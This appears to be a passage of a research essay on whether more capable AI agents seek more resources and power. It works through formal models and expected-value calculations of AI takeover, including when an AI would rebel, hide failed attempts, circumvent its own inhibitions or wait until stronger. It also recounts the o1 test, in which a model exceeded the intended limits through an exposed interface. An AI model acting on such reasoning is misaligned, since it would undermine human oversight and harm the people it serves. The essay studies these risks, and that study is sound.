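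Suppose the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 1, the action has a 16% chance of being harmful, and waiting for the human adds 0.083 to the expected value. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the chance of harm is 0.003% and waiting adds only about 0.000002. Almost any delay or inconvenience would then make the robot go ahead without asking.

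The relevant capability is knowledge of human preferences. As the robot learns more about them, it benefits less from leaving the human in charge, while the value of the action stays the same. If the robot's confidence is justified, this does little harm, because the human would almost always have agreed. But the robot calculates the benefit from its own beliefs, so a robot that is confident and wrong would see just as little reason to wait. A better model of the world doesn't prevent this mistake if the robot has misunderstood what people want.

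### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) directly models how an agent takes resources. It divides the universe into regions where the agent can act, and some actions use up or produce resources. The agent values an outcome by adding up how much it values the final state of each region. The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that may need some resources at first but returns them all and produces more. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually collect more energy than it took to make them.

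Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy takes resources from a region the agent doesn't care about if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to get more resources out of the region than it uses there, and the extra resources must let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. They also prove that an agent that does care about the region will still take resources from it if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing the region.

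This theorem compares how much an agent gains from a region's resources with how much the state of the region matters to it, which the theorem about shuffled goals does not do. Suppose an agent can achieve 100 units of value without the resources and 130 with them, a gain of 30. If the state of the region makes a difference of at most 20 units to the agent, every optimal strategy takes the resources. If the difference can be 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may leave the region alone.

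Greater productive skill could change this in either direction. If the goal is open-ended and the agent becomes ten times as productive, the totals rise to 1,000 and 1,300. The resources then add 300 units, so a concern of 40 won't protect the region. If the goal is satiable and can never be worth more than 140, greater skill might raise the totals to 139 and 140. The resources would then add only one unit, so a concern of 2 could be enough.

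Acquisition skill has a clearer effect, because an agent that is better at getting resources will find more cheap lunches. Relative strength also has a clearer effect, because in this model an agent trades with people only as long as trade gets it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it reasonable to expect trade while a machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it became so powerful that no one could stop it from rearranging the Earth, they would expect it to do so unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

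Some critics reply that there is plenty of energy elsewhere, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that this isn't enough to keep the Earth safe, because the agent could use the Earth's energy too. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and they find it implausible that collecting it would take more energy than it yields. Their argument works for an agent that always has a use for more energy and takes every opportunity, however small.

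Their example depends on that assumption. In the "Bit Universe", each region is a string of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a zero into a one. If it doesn't care about one region, it will burn all of that region's bits, or all but one, as long as there are at least as many zeros elsewhere as bits in the region. But if only three zeros were left elsewhere, it would gain nothing by burning more than three bits.

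The model also assumes an agent that finds the best possible strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model is not suited to determining when a more limited agent would start to behave like this. But they expect a sufficiently powerful system that comes close to maximizing to take the resources if it can work out how.

### Predicting choices without knowing the goal

Gallow asks how much we could predict about Sia, an ideally rational agent with random desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds only three biases.

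If Sia has at least three options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. This is because an action with a certain outcome can be wonderful or terrible by her standards, while the possible outcomes of an uncertain action tend to average out. In one of Gallow's examples, she chooses the three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He sees no general reason why gaining resources would leave less to chance, and thinks that improving her own mind might leave more, because she can't foresee what she would then choose. A takeover could leave less to chance for an agent with greater relative strength, if it could do reliably what a weaker agent could manage only by luck, but its skill would make other projects more reliable too.

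Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. In Gallow's simplest case, she can keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them and be certain to choose one particular outcome. If the values of the three possible results are independent and follow the same distribution, she has a two-thirds chance of preferring to keep her desires.

Sia's remaining bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later. If someone offers her a different prize each day and she can take only one, she will probably wait on the first day, because one of the later prizes is likely to be better. With 100 prizes equally likely to be her favourite, she has a 99% chance of waiting. But this is different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. If she can commit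 to a plan in advance and has random desires about everything that might happen, she is much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

Sia's intelligence plays almost no part in these results. They would hold for any perfectly rational agent, including one that could do very little.

Tarsney gets further by comparing everything an agent could bring about from one position with everything it could from another. He describes each possibility as a lottery, a list of final outcomes and their probabilities. He then considers a "random agent", which maximizes expected value and is no more likely to favour one outcome than another. The table shows four ways in which one position can be more powerful, and how the random agent would choose in each case.

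| The more powerful position offers | Will a random agent choose it? |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and some more | More likely than not |
| All the other position's lotteries, with room to improve on them in every direction | Almost certainly |
| A copy of the other position's lotteries with the outcomes swapped around, and some more | At least as likely as not |
| The same kind of copy, with room to improve in every direction | More likely than not |

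Survival fits the first row if the agent could stay alive and do nothing, because it could then bring about whatever would have happened without it. More money or computing power may fit the second row, if it makes the agent better at achieving whatever it wants. Any agent with preferences between outcomes would then accept at least a small risk to get more of it, though how much depends on the agent's goal. Becoming more skilled can also enlarge the set of lotteries, so an agent can gain this kind of power without taking anything from anyone.

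Most real choices give up some possibilities to get others, and the four comparisons often fail to rank them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could work for every random agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first position, where its chance of a good outcome is 100% rather than 92%. If the agent would be happy with only one outcome, it prefers the second, which raises its chance from 11% to 25%. So no ranking of the two positions by power predicts what both agents will choose.

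This difficulty largely disappears near absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome, so no other position could serve its goals better, whatever they are. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because a small change in what an agent can bring about makes only a small change in the value it can expect. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is easier to predict if future agents have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

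Greater strength relative to others can make an agent able to gain near-absolute power, but it doesn't increase how much the agent would gain from having it. On Tarsney's scale, where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, absolute power adds 0.5 if the agent's best permitted option is worth 0.5, but only 0.01 if that option is worth 0.99. Greater productive skill can therefore reduce the gain from absolute power by improving the permitted option. This is less likely for an open-ended goal, because the best conceivable outcome may be far better than anything the agent could achieve with permission.

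An agent can have power in this sense without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would give way to anyone who asked for something different. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### Goals are not shuffled at random

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is what he calls *premise shifting*. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales, for example, has more POWER when it is better able to save them. It is also unclear whether getting rid of people would preserve an agent's options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

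Another objection, *threat durability*, is that the problem might be easy to fix. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but can never leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled goals favour going there, so designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. The alternative is that a sophisticated agent would recognise all these states as much the same. But then we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

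The second answer seems right, and it limits what the calculation about random options can show. If a thousand dream states had independent random values, the best of them would be worth 0.999 on average. If the agent values them all equally, having all thousand is worth no more than having one, which is 0.5 on average. Extra options add value only if the agent cares about the differences between them. This applies to ordinary resources too, because a hundredth data centre mostly lets an agent do more of what it could already do with 99.

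Thorstad's remaining objection is *motivational inertness*. An agent acts on its actual goal and isn't influenced by what most shuffled versions of that goal would favour. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values would favour one of these crimes, but that doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a more capable agent has more harmful actions available, so more of its shuffled goals would favour harm, but its actual goal need not be any more dangerous.

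Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that some shuffled goals are likelier than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner went further in May 2023, when he added a note to an earlier blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning.

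Thorstad's objection is strong against any forecast that treats every shuffled goal as equally likely. He also expects a superintelligent agent to learn enough about morality to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but his objection doesn't show that training will produce good goals.

The objection also has less force against results that hold for each goal separately. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result involves no shuffling. It says that an agent that maximizes its goal will take resources from a region if it can get a "cheap lunch" there (resources available to take) and values the gain more than it values the region. This holds however unusual the goal is. Tarsney's second comparison likewise applies to every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. For these results, it remains open whether real systems meet the conditions, and in particular how much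 they care about what they would damage. An agent more easily meets the condition that resources are available if it is more skilled at acquiring them and stronger relative to others. Whether the gain is large enough depends on how much use the agent still has for the resources.

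## Whether capable agents need more resources or fewer

An agent that could easily take resources may still leave them alone if it has no use for them. Some writers expect agents to find more uses for resources as they become more capable, because better technology allows matter and energy to be used in more ways. Others expect a skilled agent to finish its work with what it already has. Each side is right about some goals, so the dispute is largely about which goals AI systems will have.

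### New uses for matter and energy

Bostrom points out that a resource's value to an agent depends on the technology the agent has for using it. Uranium ore, for example, was of little use in 1800. He argues that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. A superintelligence could turn them into computers that let it think faster or for longer, into simulated civilizations, or into backup systems and defences. *On Eating the Sun*, a post on LessWrong, even treats the Sun as raw material for computing.

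Bostrom applies the argument even to an agent that cares only about a small region, such as its home planet. It could use the rest of the universe to calculate better ways to arrange that planet and to build stronger defences around it. He accepts that the returns would decline steeply, but he expects new resources to keep getting easier to obtain, so the agent might never stop acquiring them.

Whether an agent stops expanding depends on which falls faster with each round, the value it gains or the value it gives up. Suppose it gains 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 units in successive rounds and gives up 8, 4, 2 and 1. It will stop after two rounds because the third would take more than it returns, even though it would take less than either of the first two. If the amount given up fell a hundredfold each round, the agent would never stop. Bostrom's self-copying spacecraft are close to this second case,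 since the agent has to supply only one of them, but almost nothing an AI system could acquire today is close to it.

Bostrom concludes that even an impatient agent will find it worthwhile to launch a spacecraft once it can. If the agent halves the value of anything for each year of delay, a spacecraft it could launch in ten years counts for about a thousandth as much now, but so do the resources needed to launch it. He leaves out a constant factor for the delay between spending those resources and benefiting from the spacecraft. This factor could be decisive for a very impatient agent, because a benefit that arrives 20 years after the launch would count for only about a millionth of its full value.

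Bostrom also says that agents may often find resources not worth pursuing if they can't easily acquire them or turn raw matter into something useful. He therefore expects the net benefit of acquiring resources to grow with technology, at least until an agent can settle other planets. He has to assume that the agent cares about the additional things it could do. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* thought that humans would probably leave the Sun alone even if they could dismantle it, because most people will want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies. Such people might have many uses for the extra computing power, but dismantling the Sun would take away something they valued more.

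### Tasks that come to an end

The engineer Eric Drexler objects to the usual picture of superintelligence as a single mind that rationally pursues its own goals, which he says researchers took from an idealized model of human decision makers (*Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019). In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems as providing services, each doing something that someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He thought such systems could eventually automate almost every human task at a superintelligent level, including the research that produces better AI.

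If Drexler is right, greater skill should usually reduce an agent's need for resources. A system that translates a book in one minute has nothing to gain from spending an hour acquiring a second data centre. The fixed-task calculation gave the same result, except when the agent also became faster at acquiring resources.

But people also have open-ended goals. An investor might tell an agent to earn as much money as it can, and it could always earn more. A company that sells a billion translations a day can use far more computers than any one translation requires. In that case the company wants to expand, and the translation system needs no goal beyond completing the next translation.

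A bounded task also limits how much an agent needs, but it may not limit what the agent will do to get it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses an example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. OpenAI gave a version of its model o1 a hacking exercise in which it had to steal a piece of text from another machine. A fault in the test stopped that machine from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that OpenAI had exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the machine with a command that printed the text.

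The model needed the interface only to get the text, but it couldn't do the task without it, so the instrumental value of that small amount of access was the full value of finishing the task. Greater skill should make such situations rarer, because a skilled agent can more often manage with the resources it has. When those resources aren't enough, greater skill also makes the agent better at getting around the obstacle.

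Yudkowsky expects models to become more persistent as companies train them on harder problems, because this training rewards them for noticing errors, going back and trying other routes. He adds that companies have little reason to stop at an easygoing AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another.

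This argument gives good reason to expect AI systems to work hard at their tasks, but weaker reason to expect them to want more resources after finishing them. A company that sells an AI service pays for the computers, so it also has a reason to prefer a model that stops when the job is done.

### When a goal is almost achieved

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) proposes that developers who can't make an AI reliably safe could at least give it goals that need few resources to satisfy. Shulman argues that the drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of winning, because a lower chance of success also weakens its motive to fight. People could weaken that motive further by credibly promising the AI something close to what it could win.

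Suppose winning is worth 1 to an AI and losing is worth 0. If people can offer it something worth 0.95, it does better to accept unless its chance of winning is above 95%. If its goal is so open-ended that the same offer is worth only one millionth, it will fight if its chance of winning is above one in a million.

The standard objection is that even an agent with a modest goal has something to gain. In Bostrom's example, an agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips to become more certain that it has 32.

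Extra checks add little to the chance of success of an agent that is already confident it has succeeded. Suppose the agent is 99% sure, and each check finds and corrects nine tenths of the remaining errors. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points to its chance of success, the second adds 0.09 and the third adds 0.009, so even unlimited checking would add only one point in total.

Bostrom's wording allows for this, since his agent continues only if checking has no relevant downside and it has nothing better to do. If each check uses resources worth 0.01 percentage points to the agent, it will stop after two checks, having used 0.02 points' worth. If greater skill cuts the resources needed for each check to a tenth, the agent will make a third check, but its total use will fall to 0.003 points' worth. Greater skill may also leave it with fewer errors to find.

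An agent with only a tiny amount to gain may still be dangerous, because it may also have very little to lose. Once the paperclips exist, an agent caught stealing computers to recount them loses only the chance to count them again, unless someone destroys the paperclips in response. If it cares about nothing else, it will steal the computers whenever the gain outweighs the risk. But if it also places a small value on obeying its owner, worth more than one percentage point, no amount of checking can justify the theft.

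The calculation is very different for a goal that an agent has to keep achieving. One example on GreaterWrong is a superintelligence that wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible. Pressing a button takes almost no energy. But if something has a 1% chance each year of releasing the button, it will stay down for 100 years on average, and an agent that halved this risk would double the time to 200 years. A goal that takes few resources to satisfy today can therefore still give an agent a strong instrumental reason to seek more security. People who hope to satisfy an AI with few resources have to assume that it has a goal it can finish, or that it trusts them to keep supplying what it wants.

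One could instead tell the agent to stop once it is sure enough of success. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested a threshold of, for example, 89% to 95%. This is *satisficing*, or accepting any option that is good enough. Yudkowsky objects that satisficing may not last, because building another AI that maximizes is also a good enough option.

A satisficer would have no particular reason to build a maximizer, but no reason to avoid it either. GreaterWrong therefore describes a more demanding design, in which the agent has a goal it can achieve with limited effort in a limited region and also loses points for its wider effects on the world. Such an agent would probably take only what its task required. Engineers would have to build in both features deliberately, and if they failed, the agent would likely seek more resources.

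### One open-ended goal among many

Most agents have more than one goal, and a single open-ended goal might be enough to make an agent want more resources. Yudkowsky imagines that training produces an AI with a hundred preferences that nobody chose. He thinks it's likely that the AI could always satisfy at least one of them slightly better by using a little more energy, and that this would be enough to make it want to enclose the Sun.

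The first step is plausible. If each of a hundred preferences independently had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of having at least one would be 99.4%. Yudkowsky thinks open-ended preferences are also simpler, because training would have to add any limit on space, time or effort. But training doesn't pick randomly among the simplest goals. Developers usually give models tasks with limited time and computing power, which might favour preferences about finishing those tasks.

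The second step depends on how much the open-ended preference is worth. In the earlier model of declining value, when e was 2, every extra unit added some value, but the total value had a limit. Such a goal meets GreaterWrong's condition for using every joule, even though it is satiable. An agent close to the limit would have little left to gain, so it would give up the rest of the universe to keep a promise it valued only slightly.

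Now suppose the value of energy has no ceiling. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion joules a second. If an agent could use all of that energy, a preference worth only one point for every billion billion joules would bring it about 380 million points each second. The preference would be imperceptible in an agent that ran on a laptop, but it would outweigh almost everything else in an agent that could enclose the Sun. The counter-reply about capability is right in this case, because an agent's behaviour could change completely while its preferences stayed the same.

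Satisfying an agent's other goals also does not guarantee that an open-ended goal will take over. An agent that has enough paperclips can usually take more energy without losing them, but an agent that wants to obey its owner may fail to do so if it takes energy without permission. Predicting that an agent's appetite for resources will grow without end requires assuming that its open-ended goal can eventually outweigh whatever it would lose by taking more. Predicting that the appetite will fade requires assuming that all of the agent's goals level off, or that the ones that don't are too weak to outweigh the rest.

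### Sparing a little sunlight

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replies that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because it would lose little by doing so, any more than the billionaire Bernard Arnault would give a stranger $77 just because he has $170 billion. An AI that had enclosed the Sun would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for the Earth, which is about the same proportion as $77 of Arnault's fortune.

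The comparison is about agents that don't care what happens to the Earth. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose them a little energy and gain them nothing, so having abundant resources gives them no reason to do it. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on a biscuit, but that almost everything depends on whether he wants to. He also notes that if an AI did want to keep people alive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body uses about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 billion watts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

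Many of the replies were about whether an AI would care about people. Yudkowsky complains that some argued superintelligences would love us like parents, which is a different argument from the one he was attacking. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, quoted and agreed with his conclusion that superintelligences that don't care about people won't spare them any sunlight.

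However, an AI would do better to leave the gap if it valued the Earth's survival at more than one part in 2.2 billion of what it could achieve with all the Sun's light. Whether having more resources makes this sacrifice smaller depends on the AI's other goals. An AI that values every unit of energy equally gives up just as much by leaving the gap when it has a thousand stars as when it has one. If the value of another unit halves each time its supply doubles, it gives up only a thousandth as much when it has a thousand stars. The large size of the solar system can therefore help people if the AI cares about them slightly and has less and less use for additional energy, but not if it doesn't care about them at all.

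### Training AI systems to want less

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before, so that the systems prefer a modest payment to a risky rebellion. They don't expect to remove the desire for resources altogether, partly because many training tasks reward an agent for getting them.

The main example is an AI that values w dollars at 1 − exp(−0.01w). Suppose it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their word, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, this is about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating.

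A strongly satiable goal makes an AI less tempted to take over the world but more tempted to commit small, safe thefts. Suppose the AI in the example could either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or wait for a 51% chance of $394. It would wait. But if the value of money to it levelled off about seven times as fast, it would steal the $10, because that would already give it most of what it could ever want.

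Greater skill could make an AI less tempted to rebel but more tempted to steal small sums. The formula has the same form as the one for all-or-nothing goals, where the chance of success was 1 − exp(−AR). If the AI wants money only to prove a theorem, becoming ten times as productive lets it get ten times as much from each dollar. An offer of about $39 would then be enough to prevent a rebellion, but the AI would steal the $10. A level of risk aversion that is safe for one model might therefore be unsafe for its more productive successor.

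The main limit on the proposal is the AI's relative strength. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI will rebel if it thinks success is more likely than payment, and that an extremely powerful AI might be almost certain of success. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal whether they are misaligned and help with safety research. If an AI already had $1,000 safely in hand, gaining the rest of the universe would add less than 0.005% of the most value it could get. A slight reluctance to harm people would outweigh that gain, but an AI without that reluctance could still rebel for it.

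An agent with such preferences would have no obvious reason to change them, however strange it looks to choose $394 over the universe at nearly the same odds. Unlike satisficing, these preferences rank every option, and the agent still maximizes expected value. Thornley and MacAskill argue that no one could exploit it through a series of trades that it would regret, and that facing the same gamble many times would not make it bolder.

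An EA Forum commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence any chosen set of preferences, and that developers who could make it risk-averse about paperclips could presumably stop it from wanting to fill the universe with them. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is an easier target because it is compatible with many different goals and because developers can calculate exactly which gamble a risk-averse agent should choose. By contrast, they say, it is hard to tell whether an AI that has written a million lines of code has followed its instructions.

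Risk aversion might also be common without special training. In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argues that very different goals lead to risk aversion about resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions. Agents with many satiable goals fit this claim well, since they will use their first resources where they help most. But an agent with even one unbounded goal could be an exception when the stakes are large enough, and Yudkowsky expects this kind of agent.

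There is little evidence about the preferences of current models. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles and then testing it on gambles with astronomically large stakes. Thornley and MacAskill report that the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

An agent's caution can also depend on how many resources it has. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) studies how limited resources shape an agent's attitude to risk, and tests open language models on a financial problem. An agent that has to stop when its money runs out has good reason to refuse a fair bet of its last $100, even if it values every dollar equally. With $10,000 in reserve, it could accept the same bet. If a model is cautious because it has few resources, its caution may disappear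 as it gains more.

The same difficulty affects any attempt to infer an AI's desire for resources from its present behaviour. Yudkowsky says that an unambitious friend's lack of interest in ruling the universe proves little, because nobody has ever offered him the chance. Qwen3-8B has never had a realistic chance to take over anything, so its answers about enormous gambles show only what it chooses in hypothetical cases.

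## When a larger gain is enough to change the choice

An AI with a realistic chance of taking power would have to compare that chance with what it could achieve without trying to take power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out this comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and revises it in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* He thinks people who appeal to instrumental convergence, himself included, have often been too vague about how an agent gets from having some reason to seek power to choosing to seek it.

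### What the agent compares

The framework covers an AI that makes plans, sticks to them, cares about at least some of their longer-term results, and thinks of seizing power in the first place. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Her best permitted option is to carry on with her job, and her *satisfaction* is how much she likes that option. Her *ambition* is how much she wants the money, given that she would have to spend it on the run under another name. Her *inhibition* is how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved. She has about a 50% chance of success, and her *failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid a failed attempt. Some failures are mild, such as an unsuccessful hack that nobody notices, and others involve the police.

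These five factors fit into one formula if the agent weights each outcome by its probability. Let S be the value of success, F the value of failure, B the value of the best permitted option and p the chance of success. The inhibition, I, counts only if the attempt succeeds, because F already includes everything the agent dislikes about failing. The attempt is worth making if

p × (S − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

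which is the same as

S − B > I + (B − F) × (1 − p)/p

The left-hand side is the instrumental margin on the power the agent could take. It has to be larger than the inhibition plus a risk term. The risk term is what the agent would lose by failing, multiplied by the odds of failure.

Suppose an agent has no inhibitions about taking power, and that success is worth 100 to it, failure 0 and the best permitted option 90. Success beats the permitted option by a margin of 10, but the attempt has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 90%. An agent with a 50% chance won't try. If it becomes capable enough to have a 99% chance, it will try, although the power is worth no more to it than before. But the same improvement might also make the agent better at its permitted work. If that raises the value of the permitted option to 99.5, the agent still won't try, because the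 attempt is worth only 99.

A larger gain could change the choice too. The table shows how large the margin would have to be if the best permitted option stayed at 90.

| Chance of success | Margin needed if failure is worth 0 | Margin needed if failure is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 | 190 |
| 90% | 10 | 21 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.19 |

If the worst outcome is worth 0, the agent needs a gain nine times as large as the one it has to change its choice when its chance of success is 50%, but less than a hundredth of that gain when the chance is 99.9%. A rise in capability that makes success nearly certain can therefore matter far more than one that doubles or triples the gain.

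### How capability changes each factor

The chance of success depends mostly on relative strength, so capability affects it more directly than it affects the other four factors. Those can rise or fall as capability grows.

An AI's reasons to seek power depend on what kind of success is available to it. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but could conquer it only by turning it into a nuclear wasteland. Similarly, an AI that could take power only by wrecking the world's power stations and data centres would have much less to gain than one that could take them intact. Becoming more capable can therefore give an AI more to gain from success, even if its goals stay the same.

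Greater capability may weaken an AI's inhibitions by giving it more ways around them. An AI with many routes to power can look for one that avoids everything it objects to, instead of having to accept whatever a single route involves. Carlsmith describes an AI with a strict rule against killing that builds another system to do the killing for it. This worry is most serious for rules that an AI follows to the letter. If the AI cares about what the rule protects, greater skill should also help it recognise when a workaround defeats the rule's purpose.

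Skill can also make failure less bad for the agent, because an agent that hides a failed attempt can go back to work afterwards. In the example above, if failure were worth 85 instead of 0, the agent would make the attempt even with only a 50% chance of success. But a more productive agent has more to lose if people catch it.

### Easy and hard takeovers

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover assumes an agent powerful enough to take over very easily and by many different routes. The risk of failure doesn't deter such an agent because success is almost certain, and its inhibitions do little to deter it because it has so many routes to choose from. It then needs only a slight preference for the world after a takeover over its best permitted option, so "only very weak forms" of instrumental convergence are needed.

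Having many routes matters as much as having an easy one. In the example, a margin of 0.1 is enough for an agent with a 99.9% chance of success and no inhibitions. If every route involves something the agent dislikes by one unit, it needs a margin more than ten times as large.

If takeover really is this easy, a slight instrumental reason can be enough to change the choice, even if the gain hasn't grown, because the downsides and risks that used to outweigh it are gone. Similarly, Tarsney's result about near-absolute power implies that power-seeking is easiest to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control.

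When takeover is harder, the details of an agent's motives matter again. An agent that wanted to recount its only paperclip would find conquest less appealing if it carried even a 1% risk of losing the paperclip. An agent may also care about things that a takeover would interrupt. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family, but who would have to leave for a month of hacking and construction to take over. A more capable agent might need only an afternoon, and would then give up much less time with its family.

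Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could take over on its own if AI progressed extremely fast, but doesn't think this is obvious. Somewhat weaker AIs would already have changed the world by then, and systems from rival projects would be close behind. Before any AI is that capable, many agents might have a moderate chance of taking over, and whether they tried would depend heavily on what they could get peacefully.

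### How good the permitted option would be

Matthew Barnett worries less about takeover than most people who write about it, because he expects AIs to do well within the law. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicts that AIs with goals unlike ours will campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property. He compares them to genetically engineered people, who might be cleverer than everyone else but would mostly work within existing institutions. He also thinks no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow those institutions by surprise.

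In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett adds that a takeover could be easy but still irrational. War is wasteful, other agents have a strong motive to resist, and an AI could lose everything if its attempt failed. These drawbacks may shrink as an AI gets stronger, but so may the advantage of conquest over trade. An AI that could lawfully buy a vast number of paperclips might calculate that it would end up with one fewer paperclip if it took over the world.

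*Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* goes further and says that power-seeking AIs could accumulate wealth lawfully "with no loss of value" by their own standards. That seems too strong for an AI with an open-ended goal, because others would still own things it could use, however rich it became. As with the earlier peace offer worth 0.95, an AI that could get 95% of what it wants through trade would still do better to fight if its chance of winning were above 95%. Barnett's more careful version of the claim holds only if the advantage of conquest shrinks at least as fast as its costs and risks.

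Barnett also cites as evidence that other people have not violently disempowered him, even though his values differ at least partly from those of almost everyone else on Earth. This is reasonable evidence about agents of roughly equal strength who depend on one another, but much weaker evidence about an agent that could copy itself and needed nobody's help.

Another commenter on the post disagrees with Carlsmith in the opposite direction, and puts the value of the best permitted option at "very close to zero". The commenter expects a misaligned AI to share almost none of our values, and doubts that people could credibly promise it a share of the future. If the permitted option is worth 1 instead of 90, the attempt in the main example is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 1%.

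The way companies treat AI systems gives this view some support. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that the law treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. If the AI expects to be shut down whatever it does, it loses nothing by trying to gain power and failing, so the risk term is zero even if its chances of success are poor. For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein think legal penalties would do little to deter it.

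Such an agent might still hold back until it is stronger. Suppose its permitted work is worth nothing to it, and its chance of success is 50% now but will be 99% next year. Waiting is better if the agent is more than about 51% likely to survive until then with its goals unchanged. A weak AI that behaves well might therefore be content with what it has, or it might be waiting.

Lawful wealth could also make a takeover more likely to succeed. Suppose it raises the value of the permitted option from 90 to 95 and the chance of a successful takeover from 85% to 97%. The richer agent has more to lose, but it will attempt a takeover that the poorer one would have rejected. Barnett's objection is also limited to violent or unlawful takeovers. A critic in the same discussion imagines AIs that lobby legally to remove limits on heat pollution, then cover the ocean floor with factories until the oceans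 boil.

### Scruples and rapid swamping

Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is an example of inhibition, because he would still refuse if his chances of getting away with it improved. He admits that he sometimes bends his scruples, but says he would not abandon them even for a great instrumental gain. He adds that very few people seek control over all of humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing.

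An AI could be less restrained if it showed what Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*, caring much less than it should about people losing control. It could also be prone to *rapid swamping*, where a feasible amount of progress towards some other goal would outweigh that harm.

Thorstad's definition depends on how much progress is feasible, and greater capability makes more progress feasible. Suppose an AI values each new prime number it finds at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at minus 1 billion. While it can find only a million primes, nothing it could achieve would outweigh the harm. Once it can find 10 billion, it fits the definition, although its values haven't changed.

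An agent that wants to find primes would still have no reason to seize control if it could find nearly as many with permission. Suppose control would always let it find 1% more. When it can find 10 billion with permission, control adds only 100 million, which is too little to outweigh the harm of seizing it. When it can find a trillion, control adds 10 billion, and the harm no longer deters it. Growing capability can produce rapid swamping if the goal is open-ended, control always adds some minimum percentage, and the agent treats the harm as a fixed cost. It would not if the total value of the primes levelled off before the agent had found a billion, or if the agent refused to trade the harm against primes.

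Carlsmith notes in the 2024 essay that the classic arguments are mostly about AIs that find a way around their inhibitions, although an AI's ambitions could also outweigh its inhibitions. The prime-number AI is an example of the second case. It needs no loophole and fully understands what it is doing.

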